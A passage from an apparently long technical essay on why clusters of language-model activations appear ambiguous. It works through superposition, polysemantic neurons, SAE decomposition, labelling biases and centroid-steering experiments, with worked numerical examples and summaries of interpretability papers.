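If most neurons are polysemantic, the texts that activate a neuron are mixed because the neuron itself responds to several meanings. Many ambiguous clusters should then split into clear groups when clustered more finely, and these groups should have different contribution vectors. This view gives researchers good reason to study SAE features, because training pushes each feature towards a single meaning.

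If most neurons have one main function, ambiguous clusters more often result from how the texts were sampled or judged. The texts may activate the neuron only weakly, or they may come from two ends of a chain whose middle is missing. The common property may also be in what the neuron adds, as with the "John" neuron. In that case, finer clustering would produce groups that still share drivers or an output, and switching to SAE features would be unnecessary.

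The views lead to different predictions, so a fairly simple experiment could help decide between them. Researchers could collect ambiguous clusters from a random sample of neurons, discard those with only weak activations, and split the rest by contribution vectors. They would then record how often the pieces had unrelated drivers and unrelated outputs. The published percentages are shares of neurons, poles or individual contributions, and cannot be converted into a share of ambiguous clusters.

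testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, offers a reason not to dismiss the rare cases. One of the original aims of this research was to anticipate how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried. A neuron's second meaning may be rare in web text and common in exactly such a situation, and a cluster that seems not worth naming could be the first sign of it.

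Clusters of whole activation vectors could be ambiguous even if every neuron had only one meaning. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that a neuron for pointed objects could take on a different role when it fires with a representation of socks. A list of what each neuron does on its own would then not include the meaning of the combination.

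## Mixed clusters and representations spread over many neurons

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, an activation vector would usually have several. The vector for a word can reflect its topic, language and grammatical role at once. A clustering algorithm puts the word in one group, and that group may reflect only one of these properties or an odd mix of them.

### Why clusters follow the heaviest feature

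Researchers often model an activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each *a* is a direction in activation space, and each *z* is a weight that measures how strongly the feature is present. For any one text, most weights are zero. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) build a theory on this formula in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They give the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal to win the Wimbledon title. Its features would include tennis, each player, a championship match, England and a decisive victory.

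As Rumbelow argues, two activations lie close together when they share their most heavily weighted features, so coarse clusters group activations by their heaviest feature and finer clusters divide them by lighter features.

Rumbelow's example is a word for a colour, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose each word has one of four colours, one of two languages and one of three grammatical roles, giving 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible words. Each of the nine values has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to the other eight. Colour has a weight of 3, language 2 and role 1, so the vector for a French noun meaning red is 3 × red + 2 × French + 1 × noun.

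Two words that differ only in colour lie √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 apart. Words that differ only in language are √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 apart, and words that differ only in role are √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 apart. When words differ in more than one way, the squared distances add up, so a difference in both language and role gives √(8 + 2) = 3.16. Leader clustering with three distance thresholds produces these groups:

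| Threshold | Clusters | What the members of a cluster share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | colour |
| 2 | 8 | colour and language |
| 1 | 24 | colour, language and role |

No threshold produces a cluster of all the French words and no English ones. French words for red and for blue are at least 4.24 apart, while some English words for red are only 2.83 from the French words for red, so any threshold loose enough to join the French words for red and blue would also admit English words.

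The vectors do contain the language, though. Multiplying a word's vector by the French direction, position by position, and adding up the products gives 2 for every French word and 0 for every English one, whatever the colour. Nine directions can describe all 24 words, whereas a clustering needs a separate cluster for each combination of features. With 20 independent on/off features, it would take 20 directions or about a million clusters.

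Some thresholds give untidy regions. If the threshold is 3 and the first word to arrive is a red French noun, its region can include red French words of every role, at a distance of 1.41, and red English nouns, at 2.83, but not red English verbs, at 3.16. If the English noun arrives before the English verb, the region contains red words that are either French or nouns. A judge would probably label it "red", but that label fails under the definition used for ambiguous clusters because it also fits the next region, which contains the other red English words.

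K-means has no threshold, so it can give different results. When it splits the 24 words into two clusters, the total squared distance is 172 if each cluster contains two of the colours and 178 if each contains one language. K-means can stop at either split, depending on where it starts, and with five or more colours the split by language would have the lower total. The result therefore depends on how many values a feature can take as well as on its weight. Each word belongs to only one cluster, so a split by language gives no information about colour.

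Rumbelow found the expected pattern in Gemma-2-2B, using 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each with a number, a colour in brackets and a different colour at the end. At a coarse resolution, the activations for the final word formed three regions, one for each final colour. At a finer resolution they formed six, one for each combination of bracketed and final colour. No region contained all the prompts with blue in brackets.

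The three coarse regions had an adjusted Rand index of 0.57 against the six pairs, the same as a perfect grouping by final colour. In a second run, where yellow appeared only in brackets, it had no region of its own at any resolution but still divided the red and blue regions at the finer setting.

A prompt's distances to the regions contained more information than its assignment to the nearest one. With three regions, the nearest matched the prompt's final colour, the second nearest matched the colour in brackets, and the furthest matched the missing colour, so recording only the nearest region loses the colour in brackets.

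Labelling can hide a light feature even after clustering has separated it. Rumbelow describes a feature for grammatical role that always appears together with a heavier feature for the word itself. Fine clusters may separate the roles within each word, but a labeller looking for shared content will report the word every time, so neighbouring clusters get the same label. Asking the labeller what distinguishes a cluster from its neighbours might help, but Rumbelow leaves that test to future work.

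Real features need not be perpendicular or have fixed weights, but some evidence supports the idea of perpendicular features. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes transformers trained on data from five independent sources, called factors. Storing all combinations of the factors jointly would take 242 dimensions, while storing each factor in its own perpendicular set of directions would take about 10, or two per factor. By the end of training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the activations, and models still tended to store the factors separately with up to 480 dimensions to spare. The factors were independent by design, which the properties of ordinary text often aren't.

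### When no feature outweighs the others

When several features have about the same weight, no single feature determines the clusters. Suppose three features represent whether a text concerns law, contains quoted speech, and mentions a date. If we write 1 for present and 0 for absent, a legal text with quoted speech but no date is 110. If the three feature directions are perpendicular and each has a weight of 1, the eight possible combinations are the corners of a cube.

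K-means with two clusters can stop with 111, 110, 101 and 011 in one cluster and the other four corners in the second. The centroids are then (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and every corner is closest to its own centroid, so no corner changes cluster. None of the three properties is present in all four members of the first cluster. The only accurate description is "at least two of the three", which few judges would think of.

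| Division of the cube | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| No division | 6.0 |
| At least two properties, or fewer than two | 4.5 |
| One property present or absent | 4.0 |

The best division puts opposite faces of the cube in different clusters, so a better run would avoid the mixed group. K-means can start from 28 possible pairs of corners. Four of these are opposite corners, such as 000 and 111, and lead to the mixed group. Another 12 are neighbouring corners and lead straight to the best division. Ten random starts would include at least one neighbouring pair more than 99 percent of the time.

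Restarts work here because all eight kinds of text are equally common. If the three properties tend to occur together, the mixed division can have the lower error. For example, in a sample of 12 texts with three of type 111, three of type 000 and one of each other type, the mixed division has a total squared error of 5.0, compared with 5.33 for a division by one property. Rerunning k-means and keeping the best result would then select the mixed division. This could happen with real text, since court reports, for example, often contain both quotations and dates.

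A judge may not notice that anything is wrong with such a group. In the cube, each property is present in three of the four members and in one of the four texts outside. Shafran and colleagues let judges accept a theme that held for a majority of 25 texts, and at the cube's rate of three in four, each property would hold for about 19. One judge might answer "legal texts" and another "quotations", and each would be partly right.

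### Superposition and polysemantic neurons are different claims

Both examples used perpendicular directions, so neither depended on superposition. A mixed cluster can arise even in a layer with enough dimensions to give every feature its own perpendicular direction.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition by the directions of features. The directions must overlap, and a single decoding procedure must still be able to recover each feature to a given accuracy. Polysemanticity, by contrast, is a property of a single neuron, which corresponds to one axis of the space. Shi and colleagues chose their definition because neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, when perpendicular features are rotated away from the neuron axes.

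A layer with two neurons and two features can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If the features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. If the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because there are only two features and their directions are perpendicular (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0).

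Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Random starting weights may give two features to the same neuron, and training can strengthen the overlap even when other neurons are free. Shi and colleagues describe this as incidental polysemanticity.

Superposition often produces polysemantic neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers trained very small networks to store more features than they had neurons. As the features became rarer in the data, the neurons shifted from having one meaning to having several, though some kept a single meaning at intermediate levels of rarity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also describes superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons, and notes that it can leave other neurons with one meaning.

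An ambiguous cluster of whole vectors therefore gives little information about single neurons. In the two-neuron layer, the features are √2 apart both before and after the rotation, because a rotation preserves all distances and angles between vectors. A clustering algorithm that uses distances or angles would return the same clusters for a layer of single-meaning neurons and for its rotated version. To learn whether a neuron is polysemantic, a researcher has to examine that neuron's own activations.

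Superposition can also mix clusters. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in a single number. Suppose that feature A adds 1 to the number and feature B subtracts 1. The sign shows which feature is present when only one is, but the number is 0 when both or neither are present. A cluster around 0 would therefore contain tokens with neither feature and tokens with both.

If two features each appear independently in 1 percent of tokens, about 98 percent of tokens have neither feature and one in 10,000 has both. Collisions this rare would not make a cluster ambiguous. Real layers have many features active at once, and many small overlaps could add up to a larger effect, but the sum of features explains mixed clusters without these overlaps.

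"Distributed representation" can refer to either composition or superposition, two ideas that Olah (2023) separates in the note *Distributed Representations*. In composition, several independent features combine to describe an object, while in superposition the code for one object overlaps with the codes for others. Olah's examples, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, show several ways neurons might represent coloured shapes.

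Suppose objects come in four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off. The way the neurons encode colour and shape determines which objects a clustering algorithm would treat as similar to a red circle.

| Code | Neurons needed | Nearest neighbours of a red circle |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per coloured shape | 16 | all other objects, equally |
| One neuron per colour and one per shape | 8 | other red objects and other circles |
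| An arbitrary on/off pattern per coloured shape | 4 | objects whose patterns happen to be similar |

With the eight-neuron code, objects that share a colour or a shape are √2 apart, and objects that share neither are 2 apart. Leader clustering with a threshold of 1.5 and a red circle as its first exemplar could group seven objects: the red circle, the other three red shapes and the other three circles. The cluster would include a red square because of its colour and a blue circle because of its shape, though these two have nothing in common with each other. A judge who saw only the list of members might find no pattern.

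Decomposing this cluster into colours and shapes would explain it. Decomposition would explain much less with the four-neuron code, where a red circle and a blue triangle could share a cluster just because their patterns differ in only one neuron. Olah points out that most colours and shapes can't be read from such a code with a simple weighted sum, so decomposition would recover the separate objects but wouldn't show a reason for grouping them.

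Composition and superposition use the same activation space, so more of one leaves less room for the other. Ten on/off neurons can represent ten features that combine freely, or 1,024 objects that never appear together. Networks can mix the two strategies if only a few features are present at a time.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes a small example of such a mixture in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers asked the model to translate the Russian word for "red", and three neurons in layer 22 fired on that word, though none of them identifies red on its own. Neuron 5039 also fires on "transparent", neuron 7405 fires on colour words in general, and neuron 10102 fires on words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

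The researchers had also trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP using a few learned features at a time. One of its features had its strongest activations only on "red". They could approximate this feature's output direction with a weighted sum of four neurons' directions, mainly 0.68 times that of neuron 5039 and 0.38 times that of neuron 7405. The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. They describe this as weak evidence that the layer stores "red" in superposition.

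Whole-vector clusters can still give clues about neurons with further analysis. In the same paper, the researchers used k-means to divide the contexts of each of 50 neurons into 16 clusters, based on the activations of the rest of the layer. A Claude model then tried to match clusters to the small sets of other neurons most closely associated with them. It succeeded about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing between two sets. Many clusters therefore have a few characteristic neurons, though the researchers also report that some activations did not belong to any theme.

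### Regions with their own directions of variation

A mixture of factor analyzers keeps the idea of clusters but also describes how the members of each cluster differ. Shafran and colleagues write an activation as

x ≈ μ + Wz

μ is the centroid of the region that fits the activation best. W contains a few directions in which that region's members vary, and z gives the activation's position along each of them. An algorithm fits the centroids and directions together.

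In the example of the 24 words, the centroid of the red region would have a weight of 3 on red, 1 on French and 1 on English, since half of its words are in each language. One column of W could be the direction French − English. A French word would have z = 1 along this direction, which gives French a weight of 1 + 1 = 2 and English 1 − 1 = 0. An English word would have z = −1, which reverses these weights. The red region therefore keeps the information about language that an ordinary cluster would lose. However, the method has to learn the same direction again for the blue region, and it does not connect the two copies.

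The researchers fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with ten directions for each region. One region in Llama covers genres of film and fiction. Moving the model's activations towards the region's centroid makes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, while moving them along individual directions shifts the output towards fantasy, television or crime. Another region contains uses of the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from government bodies and historic registers.

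The extra directions improve the fit. With 8,000 clusters, plain k-means had 1.4 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixture. SAEs were more accurate than the mixture at three of the four layers tested, which is unsurprising because an SAE can choose a new combination of features for every activation.

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows why the position within a region matters. The researchers looked for the part of an activation that the model uses for a given piece of information by altering candidate parts and checking whether the answer changed as expected. For facts about a city, such as its continent, the centroids alone worked as well as the full method. When the information was which option the model was pointing to in a multiple-choice question, accuracy was 80 percent with the full method and 39 percent with the centroids alone. A clustering that recorded only each activation's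 group would have lost information that the model was using here.

Related regions also tend to be neighbours. For 670 regions, GPT-5-mini compared typical texts from each region with those from its three nearest neighbours and counted how many neighbours had the same theme. At least one did for 61 percent of the regions, at least two for 36 percent, and all three for 20 percent. One neighbourhood consisted of separate regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise.

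These figures suggest that a concept is often spread over several clusters, so an ambiguous cluster may make more sense when viewed with its neighbours. But the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen regions. Judges might often see a shared theme even between two broad regions that are far apart, so it is hard to say how much of the 61 percent is due to nearness.

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each method's decomposition people could interpret. They measured the length of each part that a method adds up to reconstruct an activation, then calculated the interpretable parts' share of the total length. For example, if the centroid has length 10, the local offset Wz has length 3, and only the centroid is interpretable, the score is 10/13, or 0.77. Over 50 activations for each method, the mixtures averaged 0.96 and SAEs averaged 0.29.

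The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the judging procedures were different. For the local offset, graduate students compared the ten activations closest to the one in question, measured within its region, with the ten furthest away. They counted the offset as interpretable if the closest ones shared a concept that was absent or much weaker in the furthest ones. For SAE features, a language model checked whether an existing written description was related to the text. An SAE feature could therefore fail because its description was poor, while the offset needed no description in advance.

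The scoring formula also favours the mixture. A centroid is an absolute position, so its length probably includes the large offset that activations in a layer share. One good label for the centroid could then account for most of the score, even if the label explains little of what distinguishes the region. The result supports the claim that a mixture's few parts are usually interpretable, but showing that they are three times as interpretable as SAE features would require the same test for both.

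The method shares a weakness with k-means, which is that it assigns an activation to some region even if the activation is unlike anything in the training data and no region fits it well. Such activations have a high reconstruction error, so a researcher can check whether the members of an ambiguous region do too. If they do, the region may partly be a collection of activations that fit nowhere else.

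### Breaking a cluster into its parts

If a cluster is ambiguous because its activations are sums of features, decomposing those activations should give recognisable parts. Those parts should also explain why the cluster's members are close together.

SAEs suit this because they can give one activation both a general and a specific feature. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with k-means on text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. Adding k-means clusters only made the clusters smaller, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as smaller ones and added many narrow ones. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. A text about hash browns can therefore activate features for food, potatoes and hash browns together, while a fine clustering would move it out of the food cluster.

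The same paper gives an example of a mixed feature being separated into its parts. One feature in the SAE with 4,096 features responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about Autobots, characters in the *Transformers* franchise. The researchers expressed its direction as a combination of directions from the SAE with 131,072 features, which included separate features for the franchise, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. They suggest that a small SAE merges features to save space, especially when those features often occur together. They present the example as an illustration, and it concerns an SAE feature rather than a cluster, but the procedure for a cluster would be similar.

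*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) shows how to run such a comparison on many clusters. It grouped tokens by susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the training data, rather than by activations. For each cluster, it looked for an SAE feature that was active on at least 80 percent of the members, then measured how often that feature was active in 20 randomly chosen other clusters. It found a match for 259 of 510 clusters (50.8 percent). Most of the matches were specific, with the feature active on less than 5 percent of the tokens in the other clusters.

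A search for one feature per cluster would miss the mixed group from the cube, where each property appears in 75 percent of the members. To detect such a group, researchers would have to look for several features that each cover part of the cluster. The other 251 clusters might include groups like this, but they might also reflect patterns the SAE had not learned.

Random groups are an important control. An SAE returns features for any vector, and many of those features have names, so even vectors picked at random would break into recognisable parts. A researcher could compare an ambiguous cluster with random vectors from the same layer and with the nearest other cluster in three steps:

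1. Count how often each SAE feature appears in the cluster and in the two comparison groups.
2. Check whether pairs of members share features more often than pairs from the comparison groups do.
3. Subtract the contributions of the features that stand out and measure the distances again. If those features were holding the cluster together, its members should no longer be unusually close.

The cube's mixed group would pass the second step clearly, because any two of its four members share at least one property, whereas two corners drawn at random from the whole cube do so only 58 percent of the time. If an ambiguous cluster fails all three steps, its boundary may be arbitrary, or its members may share something in the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct.

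A recognisable part may also be one that the model doesn't use. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The evidence that the model uses a part would be stronger if changing that part inside the model changed the output as its description predicts. In the legal example, removing the feature for quoted speech should affect how the model continues a quotation but not how it handles dates.

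## Patterns that the sampled texts do not show

Some ambiguous clusters have a pattern that a judge could name but had no chance to see. The judge may have read texts from only one part of a neuron's range or one kind of writing. The pattern may be in the words the model produces next, which judges rarely see. The permitted labels may also not have included one that fitted.

### Texts from one part of a neuron's range

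Labelling methods usually show a judge the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most strongly. Their result is fairly old and comes from ResNet-50, an image classifier, not a language model. They switched off neurons one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. For each neuron, they then ranked the images by activation and added up the changes, starting with the highest activation.

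| Images counted, strongest activation first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 31% |
| 25,000 | 77% |

The 100 strongest images make up 0.2 percent of the images but account for 1.5 percent of the effect. A judge who saw only those 100 would still miss more than 98 percent of it. A neuron can also fire less strongly on something unrelated. One neuron fired strongly on snow and skiing, and less strongly on dog-like animals.

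By contrast, when Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest activations in a language model, its prediction error barely rose. The results conflict partly because the two studies measure effects differently. Oikarinen and Weng add up the size of every change, whether it helps or harms the network. If a neuron raises the error by 0.01 on 500 images and lowers it by 0.01 on another 500, their method counts a total effect of 10, although the average error doesn't change. Weak activations in language models may therefore matter less than the table suggests.

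A newer test on language models supports the idea that a neuron's subject can change with its activation level. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in Llama-3.2-3B and several older models on texts labelled by subject. Here, a "neuron" is one position in a layer's output vector, not a unit inside the MLP. Each neuron's activations for a given subject roughly formed a bell curve. In the neurons that responded most strongly, the curves for different subjects overlapped only slightly.

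Neuron 1525 in the Llama model responded mainly to science and technology news. Stories near its average activation were about microprocessors and video-game chips. Those near the upper edge were about business, such as subscription plans and the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and those near the lower edge included gene-altered marathon racers and soldiers voting by e-mail. A judge who saw only the top-activating stories might label the neuron "technology companies' commercial deals".

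Haider and colleagues then disturbed only the activations within a set number of standard deviations of one subject's average. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other subjects than disabling the whole neuron, or 14 on Llama. Some of that gain is automatic, because the narrower change alters fewer activations. They also chose the subjects in advance, and the curves overlapped heavily in early layers and in neurons that responded weakly. The test shows that the range can matter in language models, but not how many ambiguous clusters it explains.

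### Texts from one kind of writing

A neuron can also appear to have different meanings in different collections of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) is the classic demonstration, though BERT is now an old model. Its best-known example, neuron 221, seemed to have a clear but different pattern in each collection. Across four collections, the neurons examined had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

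Judges also found patterns in 14 percent of random sets of sentences. At that rate, chance would produce about 4 × 0.14 = 0.56 patterns per neuron, so it cannot explain most of the 2.5 patterns per neuron. The paper traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the texts, since common collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. Pooling several collections may instead hide patterns, because texts that each fit a local pattern can look unrelated side by side.

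*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the problem should be smaller for neurons that mainly predict one particular next word, because such a neuron should behave similarly wherever that word is likely. The paper's example texts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but it did not repeat the 2021 comparison on these neurons.

In a newer test, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied SAE features instead of neurons. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. For about 250 features at a time, one language model wrote a description and another scored how well it predicted the feature's activations. In the simulation test, the scorer predicted activations token by token, and in the detection test it sorted texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.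 The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how consistent the scores were:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is near 1 if each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. Suppose the variance between features is 0.03. If the variance of a single feature's score between runs is 0.01, the ICC is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75, which the researchers count as good. If that variance is 0.09, the ICC is 0.25, which is poor.

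| What changed | Pythia, simulation | Pythia, detection | Apertus, simulation | Apertus, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Features' scores hardly agreed between one random draw and a fresh one from the same collection. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile also had almost no overlap with the top ten on C4, although both collections consist largely of general web text. A feature that scores well on web pages and badly on computer code may be about web pages, but a difference in subject matter does not explain these results.

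The average scores and the descriptions gave little sign of this. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections, and the descriptions were worded similarly.

With an ICC this low, one draw of texts is a poor basis for ranking features, and a cluster that a judge rejects on one draw might pass on the next. Most of the descriptions could still be right, because the ICC would also be low if most features were about equally easy to describe, which would leave little variance between them.

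### Patterns in what the model writes next

A cluster's members may have little in common except their effect on the model's output. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents CircuitLens, a method that looks for such effects, and applies it to transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B. The method has five steps for each feature.

1. Sample 100 texts from across the feature's whole range of activations, with extra weight on the rare strong ones.
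2. For each text, find the earlier features and earlier tokens that contributed most to the activation, and hide the remaining tokens.
3. Let the model continue the text for up to 15 tokens, and mark the new tokens that the feature helped to produce.
4. Cluster the texts by how far their lists of contributors overlap.
5. Have a language model label each cluster from the tokens that remain. It may answer that it found no concept.

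Feature 612 in layer 21 looks mixed to a judge who sees only its inputs. In one of its clusters, it often fires on common words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the", but it consistently helps the model produce names of body parts, such as "knee" after "flexion in". The contributing features concern anatomy, joints and medical procedures on animals. This explains only one cluster, since another contains expressions with dashes and a third seems to depend on medical contexts.

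The pattern may also be earlier in the text. Feature 619 in layer 12 fires on words with no obvious theme. Once the method hides the tokens that contribute little, the remaining tokens show that each word refers to something already mentioned or marked by a word such as "the", "this" or "former".

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) gives broader evidence that a feature's inputs and outputs carry different information. Descriptions written from a feature's strongest inputs better predicted what activates it, while those written from its outputs better predicted its effects. The gaps were often as large as 15 to 30 percent. Combining the two kinds of description worked best on both tests.

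The gains from CircuitLens were less consistent. One test, clarity, measures whether new texts written from a description activate the feature. Adding the output tokens raised the average clarity score from 0.41 to 0.52 in layer 21 but made no difference in layers 15 and 25. The researchers also tested whether changing a feature's activation changed the output as its description implied. These scores were between 0.02 and 0.06 in every layer, close to the minimum of 0, which suggests that other features compensate when one changes. The "knee" example therefore shows that the feature contributed to the word, but not that the model needed the feature to produce it.

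Which texts CircuitLens leaves unassigned depends heavily on its distance threshold. The method measures the similarity of two texts as the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either list. Suppose two texts have five contributors each and share two. Their similarity is 2/8 = 0.25, so their distance, on the usual conversion, is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A threshold of 0.8 links them, but a threshold of 0.7 does not.

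The researchers show how the clustering threshold affects a feature that fires on colour words, mostly for clothing. At a threshold of 0.7, the method found a cluster of white clothes and a cluster of green or black bags and boxes, and left out white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock. At 0.8, it put all of them into one cluster of colour and material adjectives, which the researchers found clearer. Because the mouse and the frock join the others at this slightly looser threshold, they are not evidence of a second meaning or of one that cannot be named.

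The same setting affects how many clusters the method finds. At 0.7, features had an average of 1.05 clusters in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. The researchers interpret the layer 7 average as a sign of polysemanticity, but they also report that the setting often splits features with a single meaning. Layer 12 had the largest share of features whose texts all went unassigned. A rerun at 0.8 would help show whether the texts for each of those features really have nothing in common inside the model.

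*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* samples many continuations of one prompt and clusters them by both their meaning and the internal features that led to them. The user sets how much each counts. When the internal features count for more, two continuations with the same meaning can land in different clusters, and a judge who compared only their meanings would see no reason for the split.

### Labels that are too coarse

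A cluster may have a pattern that is missing from the list of labels, as with many of the BERT clusters. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, clustered activations from the final layer of a BERT model that they had trained to tag parts of speech. In 87 percent of the clusters, more than 90 percent of the words had the same tag. A simple count would report the other 78 or so of the 600 clusters as unexplained.

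Yu and colleagues inspected the failed clusters and found that they mixed related words, such as "Swedish" and "Sweden". No single tag covers both, because one is an adjective and the other a proper noun, but "words for countries and their people" describes them. The researchers give examples but no count, so some of the 78 may still be ambiguous.

Their work on film reviews has a similar case. The only labels were "positive" and "negative", and any cluster without a 90 percent majority counted as mixed. The model wrongly classed one negative review as positive. The cluster behind that decision included sentences that said one film "manages to charm" and another "never quite lives up to its promise". The researchers asked ChatGPT to describe the link between the sentences, and it answered that there was no clear relation. A person might call the group "reviews that mix praise with criticism",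 though this is a guess because the example shows only five sentences. The two labels could not express that description, and ChatGPT did not suggest it.

### Relations that people cannot name

Some clusters might stay unnamed even with better samples, output tokens and finer labels. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that BERT may learn relations people cannot grasp. This is reasonable, because nothing in training rewards a model for using human categories. A model could group words by a weighted sum of forty weak statistical cues that no phrase would describe.

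One could claim that any ambiguous cluster has a pattern that the sampled texts do not show, even if the cluster is an arbitrary slice of a continuous cloud of activations. The claim explains nothing unless some result could count against it, so it has to come with a prediction, such as which new texts will join the cluster.

Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a word's cluster from its activation vector. For BERT's final layer, it was right for 84 percent of held-out words. But the clustering used those same vectors, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the words in a cluster are related.

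A fairer test would use the text alone. Researchers could show a second model texts from the ambiguous cluster and from neighbouring clusters, then ask it to sort 200 new texts, half of each kind. Guessing would get about 100 right, with a standard deviation of about 7. A score of 130 would show that something in the text predicts membership, even if no one can describe it.

Even this result would not settle the matter. A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so membership of any region depends on the text, even when the region is just one half of a bell curve cut at zero. The ambiguous cluster would have to do better than arbitrary regions of the same size in the same layer. Its members should also have some shared effect on what the model does next that texts just outside the cluster do not have. A cluster that passed both comparisons would be a good candidate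 for a relation that people cannot name, a possibility that Dalvi and colleagues raised but did not test. There is no need to suppose such a relation if the cluster fails both.

### Replacing an activation with a cluster's centroid

One way to look for consequences is to put a cluster's centroid into the model and watch the output. The analysis that divided Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations into 2,048 clusters did this at layer 20. It generated a continuation of a prompt twice, once normally and once after replacing the activation vector of the prompt's last token. The replacement points in the centroid's direction but keeps the original vector's distance from the average activation:

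x′ = m + ‖x − m‖ × u

The replacement vector is m + ‖x − m‖u, where x is the original vector, m is the average of all activations, and u is the centroid's direction from m, scaled to length 1. If m is (10, 0), x is (10, 3) and u is (1, 0), the distance ‖x − m‖ is 3 and the replacement is (13, 0). The replacement is as far from m as x was, so the model doesn't receive an unusually large or small signal.

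One cluster contains the word "org" in Java import statements. The prompt ended with "import java", and the model normally continued with a standard Java library, ".io.InputStream". After the replacement, it continued as if the last word had been "org", with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", and then imported another library whose name begins with "org". Another cluster contains full stops at the ends of sentences. The prompt ended with "was", and the model normally finished the sentence. After the replacement, it wrote a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

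These effects show that later layers use the vector at that location and are affected by the centroid's direction. The labels "org" and "full stop" came from reading the cluster's members, not from these effects, though the experiment confirmed that the model's behaviour fits them. If the cluster had been ambiguous, the output would still have changed, because almost any large change to the last token's vector alters the next word.

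Two chosen examples are also weak evidence about the other 2,046 clusters. Even two successes from randomly picked clusters would be consistent with an overall success rate as low as 22 percent, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 5 percent. Each of the two clusters also gathers a single token in a particular setting, so the replacement may only have swapped one token for another. The average vector of every "org" in the data might do that as well. A stronger test would cover a random sample of clusters and compare each centroid with the nearest other centroids and with random directions at the same distance.

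Yu and colleagues ran a larger, related experiment on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They subtracted a cluster's average vector from the final vector the model uses to classify a text. This changed 44 percent of its decisions about film reviews, 46 percent of those about toxic comments and 9 percent of those on a task of comparing two sentences. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed less than 1 percent.

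The random vector is a weak control, though. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one (the typical cosine similarity is about 0.04), so subtracting it barely moves an activation along the line that separates positive from negative reviews. For film reviews, 95 percent of RoBERTa's final-layer clusters contained almost entirely reviews of one sentiment, so a cluster's average probably reflects largely the general direction of that sentiment. Subtracting the average of a different cluster with the same sentiment would test whether the individual cluster matters.

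Replacing an activation can also produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that replacing only a few directions within an activation can make the model act as if a feature had changed, even when the model doesn't normally use those directions to represent it, because the replacement can activate a normally inactive pathway. Replacing the whole vector with a centroid avoids having to choose directions, but a centroid is an average that the model may never produce by itself, so the model's response to it may not reflect its ordinary processing.

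For an ambiguous cluster, the most informative steering experiment would be to insert the centroid into many unrelated prompts and show a judge only the continuations. If most of them started a new sentence or named a part of the body, the judge could describe the cluster by that effect, even though its members showed no pattern. The judge would also need continuations produced with neighbouring clusters' centroids, because a tendency that appears with all of them does not distinguish this cluster.

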